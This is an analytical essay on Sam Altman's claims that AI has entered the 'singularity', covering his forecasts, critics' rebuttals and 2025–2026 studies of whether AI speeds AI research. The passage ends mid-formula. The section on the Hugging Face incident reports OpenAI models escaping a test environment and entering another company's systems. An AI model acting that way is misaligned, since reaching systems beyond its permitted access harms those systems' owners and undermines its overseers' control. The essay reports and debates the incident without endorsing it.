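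Altman returned to the word "singularity" in January 2025, in a six-word story he posted on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, or about how it is impossible to know when the critical moment in a takeoff happens. The second reading implies that there is a critical moment, but five months later he described the whole process as one smooth curve.

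Altman (2025) published *Three Observations*, a post on economics, between the two, in February 2025. He wrote that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

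By this measure, a model's intelligence grows linearly when spending grows exponentially. If a company multiplies its resources by ten every two years, intelligence rises by half a unit a year. Whether the spending is worthwhile then depends on how much the extra intelligence is worth. Suppose value grows exponentially with intelligence, so that V = R^k, where R is the resources and k is a constant. With k at 1, doubling the spending doubles the value. With k at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in spending brings only ten times the value, and investors would lose interest. Altman's claim that value is super-exponential means it eventually outgrows R^k for any k. He could cite scaling laws, measured over many orders of magnitude, for the link between resources and intelligence. But the case for endless investment depends on the link between intelligence and value, which is an economic judgement.

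### How *The Gentle Singularity* is supposed to work

*The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Altman posted on 10 June 2025, is the fullest account of the gradual sense. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing, and would still have some way to fall before reaching the singularity. Taken seriously, the metaphor implies that in June 2025 the world could no longer turn back but had not yet reached the singularity. Altman said in the July 2026 podcast that the world had reached it.

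AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect this to take days or weeks, and others expect it to take years. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) placed Altman among those who expect a slower takeoff.

In Altman's account, the process begins with research. Scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers can use the same tools to build better AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. But he also wrote that if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would be "quite different". Doing a decade's research in a month would be a 120-fold speed-up. Altman did not explain how research would get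 there from the twofold or threefold gain that scientists had estimated for themselves.

In a second loop, AI earns revenue, the revenue justifies more data centres, and the data centres make it possible to train and run better AI. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from September 2025, Altman set out a plan for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, though he expected this to take years. He called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promised to explain the financing later that year. The company still needed new ideas for financing, which means its earnings were not yet paying for its growth. The loop therefore depended on investors who expected earnings to cover that growth eventually.

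In Altman's account, robots would extend the process to the physical world. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way, but those robots could then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman did not say how fast their number would grow. A million robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, but in fifty if it doubled every five years. He expected automated construction eventually to bring the cost of intelligence down to near the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour a dollar would buy the electricity for some 29,000 queries.

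The last part of Altman's account is that people quickly get used to each advance and start asking for the next one. Once AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning that people come to expect them as a minimum. Rising expectations may add to demand, but Altman used them mainly to explain why enormous change would feel manageable. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

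Émile Torres, a critic of the AI industry, sees the same habit as a danger. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in The Nation, Torres (2026) argues that many people are becoming inured to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. Both descriptions could be accurate, because how easily people get used to a technology is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Altman argued this in 2017, when he described becoming addicted to the internet.

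### Problems with the gentle version

The mechanism in the essay could produce faster growth than its tone suggests. In the growth equation used for intelligence explosions, extra spending raises the speed c, and AI that does research can raise the exponent e. Robots that turn economic output into more computing power would supply one of the conditions under which growth can be hyperbolic even as ideas get harder to find. If all of Altman's feedback loops closed completely, progress could therefore be faster than exponential, and nothing in the essay guarantees that it would be gentle. It would stay gentle only if something kept the loops partly open, such as the time it takes to build a power station or the need for people to choose the experiments. In October 2025 Altman discussed one such limit, energy as the binding constraint on building chips, according to the summary of Conversations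 with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

Altman's essay also contradicts itself about when the takeoff started. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". A curve like that has no particular year in which a takeoff starts, so the essay's opening sentence has nothing to refer to. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the essay self-contradictory and pointed out that it never defines "singularity".

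Altman's main evidence for a gentle transition was that people in 2020 would have found the AI of 2025 astonishing, yet had lived through the intervening years without much trouble. This shows that people adapted to one period of progress, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which a decade of research takes a month. The claim of a gentle transition is also hard to test from everyday experience, because Altman's account predicts that not much will seem to be happening. The loops are easier to test. Researchers can measure how much faster they work with AI, accountants can compare revenue with spending on computing, and observers can count robots that build other robots.

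Reviewers noticed that the essay was trying to reassure. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis, who favours faster technological progress, called Altman hardly a disinterested observer. He thought the essay's title presented superintelligence as big but manageable, even mundane, and asked whether the timeline was too cheery and too short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for setting out his views but objected that the default outcome was very clearly not fine. Altman's essay does say that developers must solve alignment, meaning they can reliably get AI systems to act on what people want over the long term. But it treats what Altman in 2015 had called the greatest threat to humanity as one of the "serious challenges" to deal with along the way.

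### What Altman changed about the word

Matteo Wong of The Atlantic argued in 2026 that Altman has long been replacing the singularity's classical meaning with his own. Altman's writing mostly supports this, and shows that he did it openly. In 2017 he wrote that one reason people had stopped using the word was that it implied a single moment. In 2025 he used it again but described the singularity as gradual, like the merge of humans and machines, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

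Altman changed his view of when the singularity would happen and how it would feel more than his view of what would cause it. His 2025 essay still includes self-improvement, which he describes as present in an early form and possible in a fuller form later. He gave up the idea that the singularity's arrival would be unmistakable, and kept only part of the idea that it makes the future unpredictable. He wrote that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he made predictions about family life, new kinds of jobs and the price of intelligence over the same period.

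The gradual version is also less new than some comparisons suggest, including Fortune's (2026) contrast between Altman and Kurzweil. Kurzweil also thought that the transition had already begun, and he expected a long period of exponential growth to end in a merger of people and computers. Altman's innovation was to apply the word "singularity" to the middle of the process rather than the end.

If "singularity" means a process of this kind, Altman needs much less evidence to say that the world is in it. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* contrasts the essay's qualified wording with the unqualified podcast remark of July 2026. Listeners who knew the word "singularity" from Good or Vinge would have heard the stronger claim.

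### The 2030 forecast in Altman's words

Three months after the essay, Altman told *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if no model could "do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030. In that forecast, he did not claim that models would surpass humans in all domains, or even most.

Read literally, his sentence is true once a model can do one thing that people cannot, and chess computers had met that standard long before he spoke. He presumably meant something much stronger, since a world with chess computers would surprise nobody. But he did not specify how much stronger, and he gave no probability, only "very surprised". The version about all domains expresses the same high confidence in a precise and far more demanding event.

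The accompanying estimate that AI could do 30% to 40% of today's work tasks suggests that he had the weaker version in mind. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* uses the word "eventually" and gives no year, so the estimate is not strictly a dated forecast. It is also about tasks, not jobs. If AI took over a third of the tasks in every occupation, every occupation might still exist, with its workers doing more of the remaining tasks.

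An AI that outperformed people in every domain should be able to do far more than 40% of today's tasks. Cost, regulation, customers' preference for dealing with a person, and the need for a physical body might all hold the figure down, but someone who expected machines to beat people at everything within five years would still have had reason to pick a higher number. Altman has since admitted to errors about jobs and the economy, so the estimate may no longer represent his view.

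OpenAI was already short of computing power. In its report on the forecast, Fortune noted that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5, then its best public model, but could not release them because it lacked the infrastructure. That week, at a data centre site in Abilene, Texas, Altman said that everything OpenAI was building would not meet even the demand for ChatGPT.

### The dated forecasts and how they have done

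Altman made several other dated forecasts, and three had come due by December 2026. The table lists them by deadline, along with the long-range ones, and shows how strongly he committed to each.

| Forecast | When made, and how firmly | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do real cognitive work | June 2025, as something that had already happened | 2025 | True for programming; heavy use came in 2026 |
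| Systems that find novel insights | June 2025, "likely" | 2026 | Met |
| An intern-level AI research assistant | October 2025, "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025, "may" | 2027 | Not due |
| An automated AI researcher | October 2025, "plausible" | March 2028 | Not due |
| More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | February 2026, "could" | End of 2028 | Not due; no agreed way to measure it |
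| Models that do things people cannot | September 2025, "very surprised" if not | 2030 | Not due; already true if read literally |
| Superintelligence | September 2024, "possible" | A few thousand days | Not due |

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that agents had already arrived that year, which was hardly a forecast. He had made a riskier prediction that January in a post called *Reflections*, where he wrote that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's own experience suggests that he was too early, since few companies are likely to have been ahead of it in using agents. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian account of OpenAI's later figures, says that OpenAI's researchers still used agents only moderately at the beginning of 2026 and that agents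 became part of their daily work by the middle of the year.

Altman's forecast about novel insights did better. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that in 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It had been one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Altman had predicted only systems that can "figure out novel insights", and this result goes well beyond that. He had not specified a field, so an insight in mathematics is enough.

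Reporters often drop Altman's hedges. He wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", and The Indian Express turned this into a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by then. If only a handful of them existed in 2027, Altman's statement would be right but the newspaper's version would be wrong. He also called an AI researcher by March 2028 plausible, but the headline of Bellan (2025) is *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Anyone who scored Altman from press reports would judge him on bolder forecasts than he made.

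### The automated research intern

Altman announced the September 2026 target in a livestream in October 2025. He said OpenAI thought it plausible that it would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also called the targets the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, which makes them plans as well as forecasts. A chief executive can direct staff and computers towards a product he has predicted his company will build, so success is weaker evidence of his foresight than a correct forecast about the outside world would be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who joined him on the livestream, warned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern,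 Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the target. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself. It also pointed out that the definition covers only well-defined tasks, done under human direction, that take days rather than months.

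OpenAI's best-known figure, reported by Fortune (2026), is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher who used coding agents was running more than $600 worth of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million a year.

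These figures measure how much work researchers hand to agents. They do not show how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. An agent that spends a day on an experiment nobody needed still adds to the total. Experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to a measure of output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

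A less publicised figure is more relevant to the target. According to Irtafax, more than half of the agents' successful runs in the previous six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows for human direction and most human interns ask for help at least once a day. But the definition also includes tasks of a few days, which give an agent more chances to go wrong. The figure also covers only successful runs. To judge whether the system works as an intern, an outsider would want to know how often it fails and how long researchers spend identifying the failures.

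OpenAI probably met its target by its own definition. Its system could do some research tasks lasting several days, with a person in charge, and its staff used the system heavily enough to suggest that they found it useful. The definition didn't require a particular success rate or a reduction in the time people spend supervising.

The March 2028 target is harder because it calls for a different kind of work. OpenAI divided AI research into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Agents did more work across these phases between January and August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that they still rarely did high-level planning. People still set the priorities, assessed the results and decided which systems to develop or deploy. A researcher makes many of these decisions, which an intern can leave to someone else. OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose.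 It says that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely and that development should depend on keeping human control. Chalmers included a deliberate decision to hold back among his defeaters.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This is his most sweeping forecast, and it may be impossible to score, because intellectual capacity has no agreed unit and the result depends on which one is used. Measured by working time, OpenAI's research organisation passed the halfway mark in the summer of 2026, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about three-quarters of the total. But people were still choosing the research directions and judging the results.

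## July 2026: the podcast remark and the arguments against it

### The rest of the interview

In his answer to Ti Morse, Altman soon turned from the singularity to who should control AI. He saw no single tipping point in AI's progress, but The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "we are somehow in another one of those decisive periods", like the one when OpenAI started, and that "the curve can go one way or another".

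These statements are compatible if AI advances smoothly but people make the important decisions about it in bursts. Altman also can't have meant by "singularity" that events have already escaped human control, because he says people can still choose which way the curve goes.

He warned of "AI authoritarianism", meaning that people might respond to real safety and economic problems by putting one model, or the company behind it, in charge as "the machine god". He called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push back, though the quoted passage doesn't name the companies. He said humanity had always lost in the long run by trading liberty for safety, so OpenAI would let people use the technology as they wanted.

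"Always" is too strong, since governments restrict who may own plutonium and few people regret it. Another story from the interview complicates his argument by suggesting that people who are free to use a technology as they like may still not use it as they would have chosen in advance. While OpenAI was building Sora, a video app it has since closed, Altman deliberately got himself hooked on TikTok to learn about such apps. He thought he had it under control when he was using it for ten minutes before bed. Then he spent an hour on it one night, and about three hours one Saturday afternoon, enjoying it and knowing it was bad for him.

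### The Hugging Face incident

In the passages that news outlets quoted, Altman doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, but reporters connected the break-in to his remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was easy to see why Altman might have a point, and then described the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* also linked the two events in its headline. Elon Musk, who had been declaring the singularity since January, did so again in reply to a post that listed the incident among recent advances.

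Some of the replies to Altman therefore address an argument that other people made. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that escaping a test environment would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

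Jackson's reply is a good argument against treating the incident as proof that AI has become independent. It is much weaker against the self-improvement sense of "singularity", because I. J. Good's machine needs no goals of its own, and Good hoped it would be docile. An obedient system could still start an intelligence explosion if it designed a better successor whenever its owners asked for one. Jackson's reply also does not affect the gradual sense, because people remain in charge throughout in Altman's account.

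The reply only partly succeeds against the sense of "singularity" that means unpredictability. People set the goal, but the models pursued it in a way OpenAI hadn't anticipated, and knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do. Still, one surprise in a test doesn't show that nobody can foresee what comes next.

Other critics thought the incident mainly showed poor security. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, made this argument in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* and saw no sign of superintelligence in the incident. Poor security would explain why the models succeeded, but it doesn't show how capable they were, because they might also have been able to get past stronger security.

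The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that people can still shut AI off, and that it is mainly greed that stops them. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has physically escaped human control. But his explanation points to another way of losing control, in which each company could stop but none does. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, described this problem at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. He called it a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that takes longer to make its system safe falls behind one that does not. Such competition can happen with any profitable technology, so it isn't evidence of a singularity in any sense, but it does make people's ability to shut AI off less reassuring.

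### Do fixed weights rule out self-improvement?

Riemer and Peter (2026), both professors at the University of Sydney, raise a more technical objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They point out that a language model's weights, the values that training adjusts, are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from doing so. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data selected by people, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy.

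This refutes the idea of a program that grows cleverer while it runs, which some readers may have pictured when ABC News wrote that the technology "can improve itself". Good's idea is unaffected, because in his account a machine designs a better machine. The designer can stay exactly as it was, just as human engineers can build a faster computer without rewiring their own brains.

Suppose a company takes four months to produce each generation of models, and each generation helps enough with the design work to make the next one 1.5 times as capable. Capability then rises about 3.4-fold in a year and 38-fold in three years, although no model changes after its training ends. If later generations contribute more, growth speeds up further. Fixed weights do limit this process. If every new generation takes at least some minimum time, capability is finite at every date, so it cannot become infinite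 after 2.9 years as it does in the equation. This does little to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, because its defenders already expected physical limits to stop it.

Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models contribute to their successors by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing the software around an AI system. Their stronger point is that people start and manage each round. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers needed for training. A fully recursive loop had therefore not arrived by the summer of 2026.

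But a loop can be partly automated. If AI does half the work of producing the next model and people do the rest, progress may already be faster than it would be without AI. Riemer and Peter's argument can't show how much faster, because the weights are fixed whether AI contributes 1% of the work or 99%.

Crowcroft made a different objection to treating AI's help as evidence. People have always used tools to make better tools, he said, and programmers have long done it with compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers have used each generation of compilers to build the next without setting off an explosion. In the growth equation, this means there was feedback, but the exponent was too low or people remained the bottleneck. Anyone who argues that AI is different would need to show that it can take over the work that compilers left to people.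 Crowcroft accepted that AI improvements achieved mainly by using AI are "certainly a thing slowly arriving".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion Thorstad criticised, was more sympathetic. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He compared using AI to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

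Bostrom's point that AI lacks continual learning and Riemer and Peter's point that a model's weights are fixed describe largely the same fact. Bostrom takes it as a measure of how far the process has to go, while Riemer and Peter conclude that the process has not begun. Bostrom's reading is better supported, because developers can give an agent written notes from earlier work and include records of that work when they train the next model. Both methods are clumsy compared with the way a person learns a job, but they let experience accumulate. The lack of continual learning does count heavily against any claim that AI already equals people in every domain, since almost every adult can learn on the job.

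### "Surpass" without a single scale

Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". They add that human intelligence depends on a living body with needs, whereas a model between prompts is a static mathematical object.

When AI is better at some tasks and humans at others, which is ahead overall depends on how much people value each task. AI is ahead for someone who cares mostly about contracts and code, but behind for someone who cares about looking after a toddler. So the objection defeats Business Insider's version of the claim, in which AI's general intelligence has already overtaken ours.

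This argument does not refute the "all domains" version of the 2030 forecast. If machines did better than people at every intellectual task, they would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted, and people can check this one domain at a time, without a common scale. The lack of a body matters only in domains that need one, because the forecast is about how well machines do tasks, not how they do them.

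The objection doesn't rule out the self-improvement sense of "singularity" either. Chalmers argues that skill at programming or AI research could be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and a system could be very skilled at either without having common sense about toddlers.

Riemer and Peter also treat their two-part definition as the precise meaning of "singularity" and credit it to Vinge, but the routes to the singularity that Vinge described included biologists improving the human brain. If the word means an accelerating or gradual process, that process can begin before either self-improvement or superhuman intelligence is complete.

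### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Like Altman in 2025, Bostrom compared the singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon a traveller can cross without noticing. It may likewise be impossible to know exactly when the world has entered the singularity.

The black hole comparison is a reply to people who dismiss Altman because ordinary life has not changed much. But if people would notice nothing on crossing the horizon, Altman would notice nothing either, so his sense that "this is the moment" is weak evidence. A physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass and spin, whatever the traveller feels, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

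The neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because every point on an exponential curve seems critical to the people at that point. The same reasoning undermines the idea of a "knee" in Kurzweil's curve.

Seth said the singularity itself requires AI that is good at everything and changes everything. AI was very good at coding and mathematical proofs, he said, but not at common-sense reasoning or acting in the real world. By that standard, Altman was wrong in July 2026. But the standard is closer to superintelligence than to the start of a takeoff, and it excludes the gradual sense of "singularity" by definition.

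### Has anyone defined the term?

Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives who announced the singularity had defined it, and nobody but him had asked them to. His reply was more thorough than most because he then tried several definitions.

He saw no age of abundance and no technology growing beyond human control. He also saw no merger of people and computers through brain implants, which is how he understood Kurzweil. He didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee, but he offered little argument for this beyond endorsing an entrepreneur's dismissal of the recent talk as public relations. He called the claim "laughable" by Good's definition. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten hard tasks listed in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

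Marcus is right about Good's wording, but his ten tasks do not test Good's mechanism. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and laughing at the right moments in a film (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). A machine could fail both and still excel at designing AI systems. The list is better evidence about whether AI has overtaken people in every area than about whether it has begun to speed up its own development.

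He never tests the gradual sense, the one Altman had explained at length, because he dismissed the 2025 essay as self-contradictory. The closest he comes is what he calls the Klarna effect, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that some executives were adding staff because of AI's costs and limitations. This counts against the claim that AI is already transforming work, but it has little bearing on self-improvement, because a laboratory could automate much of its research while other companies were still learning to use AI. Axios similarly argued that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

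Two other critics came close to accepting Altman's claim in its gradual sense. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week quotes from Forbes, thought Altman might be right that a gentler singularity was under way, but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, wrote that a feedback loop was beginning to form, but that people built, directed and gated it. He concluded that the world was at most watching processes that could eventually lead to the singularity. Altman would call those processes the singularity, so on that point he and Hoque disagree about what the word means, which no measurement will settle.

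### Hassabis's "foothills"

Marcus thought "foothills" was a safer word, and Demis Hassabis, who used it, had offered a definition. Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference on 19 May 2026, two months before the podcast, by saying that people would look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". This wording, which he qualified with "I think", comes from the blogger Reece (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* has the shorter "We're at the foothills of the singularity", without the qualifier or the reference to looking back.

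Hassabis chose the line deliberately. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated it. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to take AI more seriously. At Stanford that week, he explained that by "singularity" he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. He thought its effects would be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast.

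Hassabis's definition shifted somewhat. He told Semafor that the word "means the era that we're in", but at Stanford he described it as an era that people would enter when AGI arrived. The Stanford version fits the metaphor better, since someone in the foothills hasn't reached the mountain. It also makes his claim easier to test than Altman's, because it depends on a dated forecast. If AGI still seems far off in 2035, he will have been wrong that we were in the foothills.

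Hassabis told Axios that the world was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. This is close to what Altman had called a larval version of self-improvement a year earlier. The two men agreed about how the process worked but disagreed about whether its early stage already counted as the singularity.

### Huang and the argument from commercial interest

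Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that talk of a singularity was "all made up". The Week lists him among the sceptics who were reacting to claims by Altman, Musk and Hassabis, but he wasn't answering the podcast. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reported his interview on 23 July, two days before Morse released the episode. Huang was attacking predictions of human extinction and mass unemployment, and he urged politicians not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not happened.

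The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* describes Huang's evidence about jobs. He said the number of radiologists had risen by about 20% and paralegals by about 10%, because AI helps with tasks and a job is more than its tasks. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether AI is helping to build better AI, so Huang's reply doesn't refute Altman's claim in any of the four senses of "singularity". At best, it is a warning against treating a forecast as a fact.

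Huang's dismissal is hard to reconcile with his 6 September post on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI's Astra had achieved AGI and had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Roytburg notes that Huang gave the number as 300,000 in an earlier version, which he deleted. If the singularity is the era around AGI's arrival, as Hassabis defined it, then Huang announced in September what he had called made up in July. He could reply that AGI is a product and the singularity is a story about its consequences. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a much narrower idea than Good's or Vinge's.

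Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because more AI means more sales of Nvidia's chips. But calming fears that might lead to regulation also helps Nvidia, so the same incentive can explain both of these nearly opposite statements equally well, and it can't show which is true.

Altman's interest was at least as strong. When he spoke to Morse, OpenAI was preparing for a share listing, which has since been postponed. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030. A company in that position needs investors to believe that something extraordinary is happening. Hoque made the same charge against Hassabis, whose company builds AI, and against Musk, whose company Neuralink puts implants in people's brains.

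Altman's interest in the listing is a reason to give his statement less weight as evidence, but not to count it as evidence against him. Suppose there was a 90% chance that he would say the singularity had begun if it had, and an 80% chance that he would say so if it had not. Someone who thought the chances were even before hearing the podcast should then raise their estimate only to about 53%. His interest also cannot explain where the idea came from, because he was already writing in 2017, long before the listing, that a gradual merger of people and machines had begun.

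Tom's Hardware cited OpenAI's finances as direct evidence against a singularity. It argued that in an intelligence explosion, the capability gained from each unit of computing should climb steeply, whereas OpenAI's figures showed the cost of capability rising. The cost of running OpenAI's models had grown fourfold in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin had fallen from 40% to 33%. But the total cost depends on usage as well as the cost of each query. It would also have quadrupled if the cost per query had halved and customers had sent eight times as many queries. The lower margin shows that these costs grew faster than revenue, which is a reason for investors to worry, but it doesn't measure how much capability a given amount of computing produces or how much of any improvement came from AI.

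## 2025 to November 2026: is AI speeding up AI research?

In the self-improvement sense, the singularity has begun only if AI is already speeding up the development of better AI. From 2025 on, researchers tried to measure this effect. They started with individual programmers, and by late 2026 they were studying the effect inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

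METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they were already planning to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mainly on the tasks it suits, and the comparison would have overstated its benefit. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

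The follow-up started in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. An 18% cut means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial cut to a 9% increase, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

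METR didn't trust these numbers, because the developers who gained most from AI were dropping out. Some refused to do half their work without it for the $50 an hour METR was paying, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, a saving of 90%. METR concluded that the estimates probably understated how much AI sped up the work, and that its data were very weak evidence of how much had changed since early 2025.

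Surveys avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up AI to answer a question, but they depend on people judging their own productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was. The two can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour, instead of a week by hand, has saved a lot of time, but the project may not need the chart. The median answer for speed was three times, while the medians for value, which METR measured with three differently worded questions, were between 1.4 and two times.

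METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents looking back to March 2025 put the gain in value for that month at 1.3 times, although it fell during the trial in which AI had slowed developers down. These were different people answering a different question, but the contrast is a reason to discount self-reports from 2026 too.

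Even perfect versions of these studies would measure only how fast people work. Faster programmers don't necessarily make AI improve faster, because they may have to wait for computing power or may write code that doesn't affect the next model.

### Did the models improve faster?

Another approach is to check whether the models are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to the history of four measures of AI ability, and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported a similar change in a widely used measure called the time horizon, which had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half. The time horizon is the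 length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

The acceleration is poor evidence for self-improvement, because Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with that technique, and a good human idea can speed up progress without AI contributing to the research or progress continuing to accelerate. Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much.

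### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

In July Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure implied for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done. This was a personal opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it. Kwa used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

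Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

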